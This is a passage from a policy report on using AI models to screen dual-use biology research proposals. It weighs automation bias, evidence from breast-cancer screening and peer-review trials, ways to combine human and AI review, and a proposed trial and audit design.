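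Majority voting would lose some of the benefit of using several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A reviewer looking for rare dangers should therefore pay attention to a lone objection. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) supports choosing models for their independence. Its best method of combining 15 models gave more weight to those with unusual errors, and individual accuracy made almost no difference.

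Running a fixed set of test proposals after every update would catch many changes in a model's verdicts. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. If 12 of 200 verdicts change, the share is 6%, and someone should examine all 12, since some may be improvements. Suppliers can change a model without announcing it, so universities should also run the test on a regular schedule. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

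A new blind spot is harder to detect than a shift in average scores. If a model catches all 60 dangerous proposals in a test set, its true miss rate for similar proposals could still be as high as 5%. The set would need many examples of each kind of danger, and it would itself be a sensitive document. Its maintainers would have to keep it secret from suppliers, who might otherwise train their models on it. They would also have to add new cases as biology changes, and the set would still cover only dangers that someone had thought of.

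Local reviewers can find some of the dangerous proposals that a shared model misses. The 2026 policy keeps the universities' IREs, which could read a random sample of the proposals the model had passed, without knowing its verdict. Suppose the model passes all ten dangerous proposals in the earlier example, each university's IRE reads one in ten of its passed proposals, and it catches 80% of the dangerous ones it reads. The chance that at least one IRE discovers the problem is then 57%, rising to 81% after another ten such proposals. The discovery would protect the other nine universities only if they heard about it, and the policy contains no procedure for one IRE to warn the rest.

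## Whether people catch an AI reviewer's mistakes, and how to test it

Local reviewers can catch a shared model's mistakes only if they keep judging proposals for themselves, and automation bias can stop them from doing so in two ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, draws on earlier automation research to distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A committee would make an error of commission if it stopped a harmless tuberculosis study because an AI flagged it, and an error of omission, which could do far more harm, if it approved a dangerous study because the AI didn't flag it.

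Nobody seems to have tested how well people correct an AI's reviews of dual-use proposals. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, peer review and laboratory experiments.

### People and AI deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. On tasks with a fixed set of options, such as approving or rejecting, that second gap was 0.27. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as they would under the assistance position.

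The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI. If so, a committee's check helps most while the committee is the better reviewer, and it could make decisions worse once the AI becomes better.

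The pattern also holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, although only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. Combining people and AI worked better when they handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, so some of the figures may be wrong.

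Doctors diagnosing written cases are closer to a committee reading a proposal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a redesigned version that compared its analysis with the doctor's. Working through the same cases, 70 doctors raised their scores from 75% to between 82% and 85%, below the AI's 87%. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Unlike proposals reviewed for dual-use risk, these cases had answers that experts could grade, and every patient had something to diagnose.

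### Wrong advice and missing warnings

In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI. According to Sánchez, the researchers first showed them ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to build trust, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real systems make fewer mistakes than this fictitious one, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it would in practice.

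A smaller study measured errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If an AI reviewer missed 10 dangerous proposals, then at those rates people working alone would let about 3 of them through, and people relying on the AI would let through about 6.

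Training may not solve this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the result casts doubt on the training and reminders that Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest for ethics boards. People can also defer too much to each other. Doctors given the same wrong advice did about as badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so an IRE that always follows its only virologist has a similar problem.

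People also ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy didn't improve on average with an AI that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Dual-use review would encourage this, because at the 95% accuracy considered earlier, an AI reviewer would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct flag. Committee members might then stop taking its flags seriously.

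The design of the software can make either error more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If a reviewer can accept a verdict with one click but must write a page to overrule it, many wrong verdicts will stand. Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is much easier than doing the task, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A committee can quickly check an AI's claim that a proposal omits a safeguard, but not its forecast of how far a resistant strain would spread.

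### Rare dangers

Most committee members will rarely see a dangerous proposal, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. Even trained mammogram readers missed a known cancer 30% of the time when researchers slipped the mammogram into their normal work.

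Majority voting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of missed cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A majority is more reliable than its members only if each is right more than half the time. An IRE would therefore be safer if any one member could escalate a proposal, although this would also produce more false alarms.

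In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by giving people practice cases, half of them positive, and by asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no. Universities could easily copy both methods. The effect may be weaker in committees, because reading a proposal for an hour and discussing it is very different from glancing at a cell, but nobody appears to have measured it there.

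A more accurate AI reviewer could make its mistakes harder for people to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that as a system becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and inspectors become more likely to miss those that remain. Greater accuracy may also not offset a rise in applications. If AI tools triple the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

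### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence that people and AI can find rare dangers together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

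Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group appeared between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed normal. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group did not do substantially worse, which is what the trial was designed to test.

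Like dual-use review, MASAI involved real cases that were rare and serious. But a radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, and follow-up reveals most missed cancers within two years. A committee must predict what an experiment will produce, and may never learn that it was wrong. MASAI's division of labour would still be easy to adapt, with one IRE member reading each proposal that the AI rated low-risk and the full committee reading the rest.

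A larger German study shows more of how people responded to the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it. They chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, and some of the researchers worked for the company that made the AI.

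The system tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 on unclassified ones. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged images, but may have missed others by reading so fast. The system also had a "safety net", which raised an alert if a radiologist called a highly suspicious image normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

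### Feedback to peer reviewers

The largest randomised study of AI in peer review, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. It assigned 22,467 reviews to receive optional comments from an AI system and 22,364 to receive none. The system pointed out vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and rude remarks. Among reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Other researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 comparisons.

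The feedback had little effect on decisions. Average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with AI feedback on at least one review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Like an IRE's members, these reviewers were experts reading long technical documents. But the AI criticised their reviews and never judged the papers, the conference accepted almost a third of submissions, and no later event could show which decisions were right. The study supports a modest use of AI in dual-use review, such as asking a committee that has written "raises DGOF concerns" to name the outcome it fears. It provides little evidence about whether people would notice a wrong verdict from an AI.

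### Four arrangements

The earlier formula for two equally accurate models extends to readers with different miss rates, p and q, where r is again the correlation between their errors:

chance that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose people miss 20% of dangerous proposals and an AI misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 2% of dangerous proposals get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 8% get past both, so the AI still catches more than half of what people miss.

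A correlation of 0.5 between an AI's misses and people's misses is plausible. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of those that appeared later. If radiologists miss 20% of cancers, the correlation is about 0.5. Some of the later cancers were probably impossible to see at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the earlier images for 119 such cancers and found no visible sign in 68.9% of them. A proposal can likewise omit the fact that makes it dangerous, and then a second reader of the same text won't help.

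The table applies these miss rates to four ways of using an AI reviewer. It also assumes that people who have already committed to a view accept half of the AI's correct warnings, and that new reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous proposals an AI audit flags.

| Arrangement | Missed out of 100, independent errors | Missed out of 100, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 | 20 |
| AI filters first, and people read only what it flags | 28 | 22 |
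| AI reads second, and either can escalate | 2 | 8 |
| People commit to a view, then see the AI's | 11 | 14 |
| AI audits proposals that people declared harmless | 6 | 10 |

**AI filters first.** This saves the most work but misses more than people alone, because a dangerous proposal is stopped only if both the AI and a person flag it. Correlated errors reduce the additional misses, since the AI then discards more of the proposals that people would have missed anyway. People might also do better than the table assumes, because dangerous proposals would be less rare among those they read. Still, it would be safer to use the AI to decide which proposals get the most attention, as MASAI did, than to let it clear proposals that no person has reviewed.

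**AI reads second.** The AI and the committee judge every proposal separately, and either can send it for fuller review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used this arrangement for mammograms. Radiologists didn't see the AI's result, and a high AI score sent an image to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement keeps the miss rate low but produces extra false alarms. The AI must not see the committee's view either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't.

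**Members record their judgments before seeing the AI's.** They may then change their minds. Kunar found that untrained volunteers missed fewer rare cancers when AI cues appeared only after a first look, with no increase in false alarms. When the cues were optional, volunteers used them in just 34% of trials, so consultation should be compulsory. However, doctors in Everett's trial made better final decisions when they saw the AI's opinion first, and people who expect a machine to check their work may search less carefully.

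**AI audits proposals declared harmless.** This resembles the German safety net, except that a new reviewer would examine each alert. It would help most with proposals that never reach an IRE, because the brief checks they get may well miss more than 20% of the dangerous ones.

The most promising combination is to have an AI separately read the proposals that reach an IRE and audit those that don't. Its advantage over human review alone is still hypothetical because the miss rates and the correlation in the table are assumptions, though a trial could measure them.

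### A trial of committees and models

The trial should start with about 400 proposals, half of which ought to be escalated. With 200 dangerous proposals in each group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 10% one. It could run as follows:

1. **Choose the proposals.** Some would come from agency files, with names removed, and others would be invented, including pairs that differ in one important detail. Researchers should report the results separately, since a model may have learned about old projects during training.
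2. **Set the reference.** A panel of about 15 experts, none of them on the committees being tested, would classify each proposal independently and then discuss it. This is a substitute for a true answer, with the weaknesses described earlier, so the panel should record how far its members disagreed.
3. **Collect the judgments.** Twenty five-member committees would each read 60 proposals, so that three committees judged each one. A few would return months later with superficial changes. Five AI models would read all 400 proposals ten times each.
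4. **Score them.** One set of scores would measure consistency between committees, between models, and between repeated judgments by the same reviewer. Another would count misses and false alarms against the panel's answers. Both should separate clear cases from borderline ones.

If each member spent two hours on each proposal, the committees would need about 12,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost $1.2 million, about a quarter of what Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending on biosafety research each year. The 20,000 AI readings would cost around $10,000 at the 50 cents per review that Thakkar and colleagues paid.

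A second round, with new proposals, could compare the four arrangements with people alone and AI alone. Researchers would plant some wrong AI verdicts and count how often these led reviewers to abandon a correct first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure of automation bias. Researchers should also count how often correct AI verdicts led reviewers to correct a wrong first judgment, because a committee that ignored the AI would get a perfect score on the first measure.

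The main weakness of this design is that committees would soon notice that half the proposals were dangerous. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers missed cancers when prevalence was 1% that they found when it was 50%. The trial would therefore make committees look more vigilant than they are in ordinary review.

The next stage should use real proposals at the universities taking part. An AI would read each one, and the researchers would record its verdict without showing it to the committee. New reviewers would later examine every disagreement, plus a random sample of agreements, without knowing which verdict was the AI's. Checking agreements matters because the committee and the AI may miss the same danger.

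Keeping every verdict secret would be unethical if the AI had spotted something the committee missed. An independent monitor should therefore see the verdicts before any work begins and have the power to halt a project, much as safety boards can stop clinical trials.

This stage would show how many false alarms the AI raises and how often safeguards stop it from reading a proposal. It would show less about how many dangerous proposals the AI misses. If 20 of 10,000 real proposals needed escalation and the AI caught 19, its true detection rate could be from about 75% to nearly 100%. Researchers could learn more by adding invented dangerous proposals to committees' normal work, with the universities' consent, as others did with mammograms. Planted cases are better for measuring vigilance than for improving it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases did not help readers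 find more cancers than having two people read each image.

### Auditing the proposals declared harmless

The ITPRB's power to audit a random sample of negative attestations, up to 25% a year, already provides a way to look for misses. If investigators declared 6,000 proposals harmless, the panel could audit 1,500. Suppose it found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, would be:

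3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%

At most about 12 of the 6,000 attestations would then be wrong. If the auditors missed a fifth of the wrong ones, the limit would rise to 15, or 0.25%. The same sample could test an AI reviewer that had passed all 6,000 proposals.

The 0.2% limit applies to the share of proposals declared harmless that were dangerous, which is different from the share of dangerous proposals that investigators missed. If investigators had correctly declared 8 proposals dangerous and wrongly declared 12 harmless, they would have missed 60% of the dangerous proposals despite a clean audit. To estimate the share missed, the panel would also need to know how many proposals investigators had correctly declared dangerous.

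A random audit is better at estimating how common mistakes are than at finding them. If 12 of the 6,000 attestations were wrong, a random quarter would contain about three of them. An AI that flagged 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the rest would flag about 310 attestations, including about 11 of the 12 wrong ones. The funding agency could check those 310, since it must already look for research that applicants failed to declare. It would still need the random audit to find what the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, supports using both methods. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, while 25 met it by combining those reviews with ordinary ones.

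The policy's wording could prevent the audit from working. The policy allows the panel to audit "all negative attestations", but requires agencies to send the panel attestations only for potential DGOF research and certain international projects. If an investigator wrongly declares a study harmless and the agency agrees, the panel may never receive the attestation. The U.S. Government could fix this in its guidance by requiring agencies to give the panel a complete list of negative attestations to sample from.
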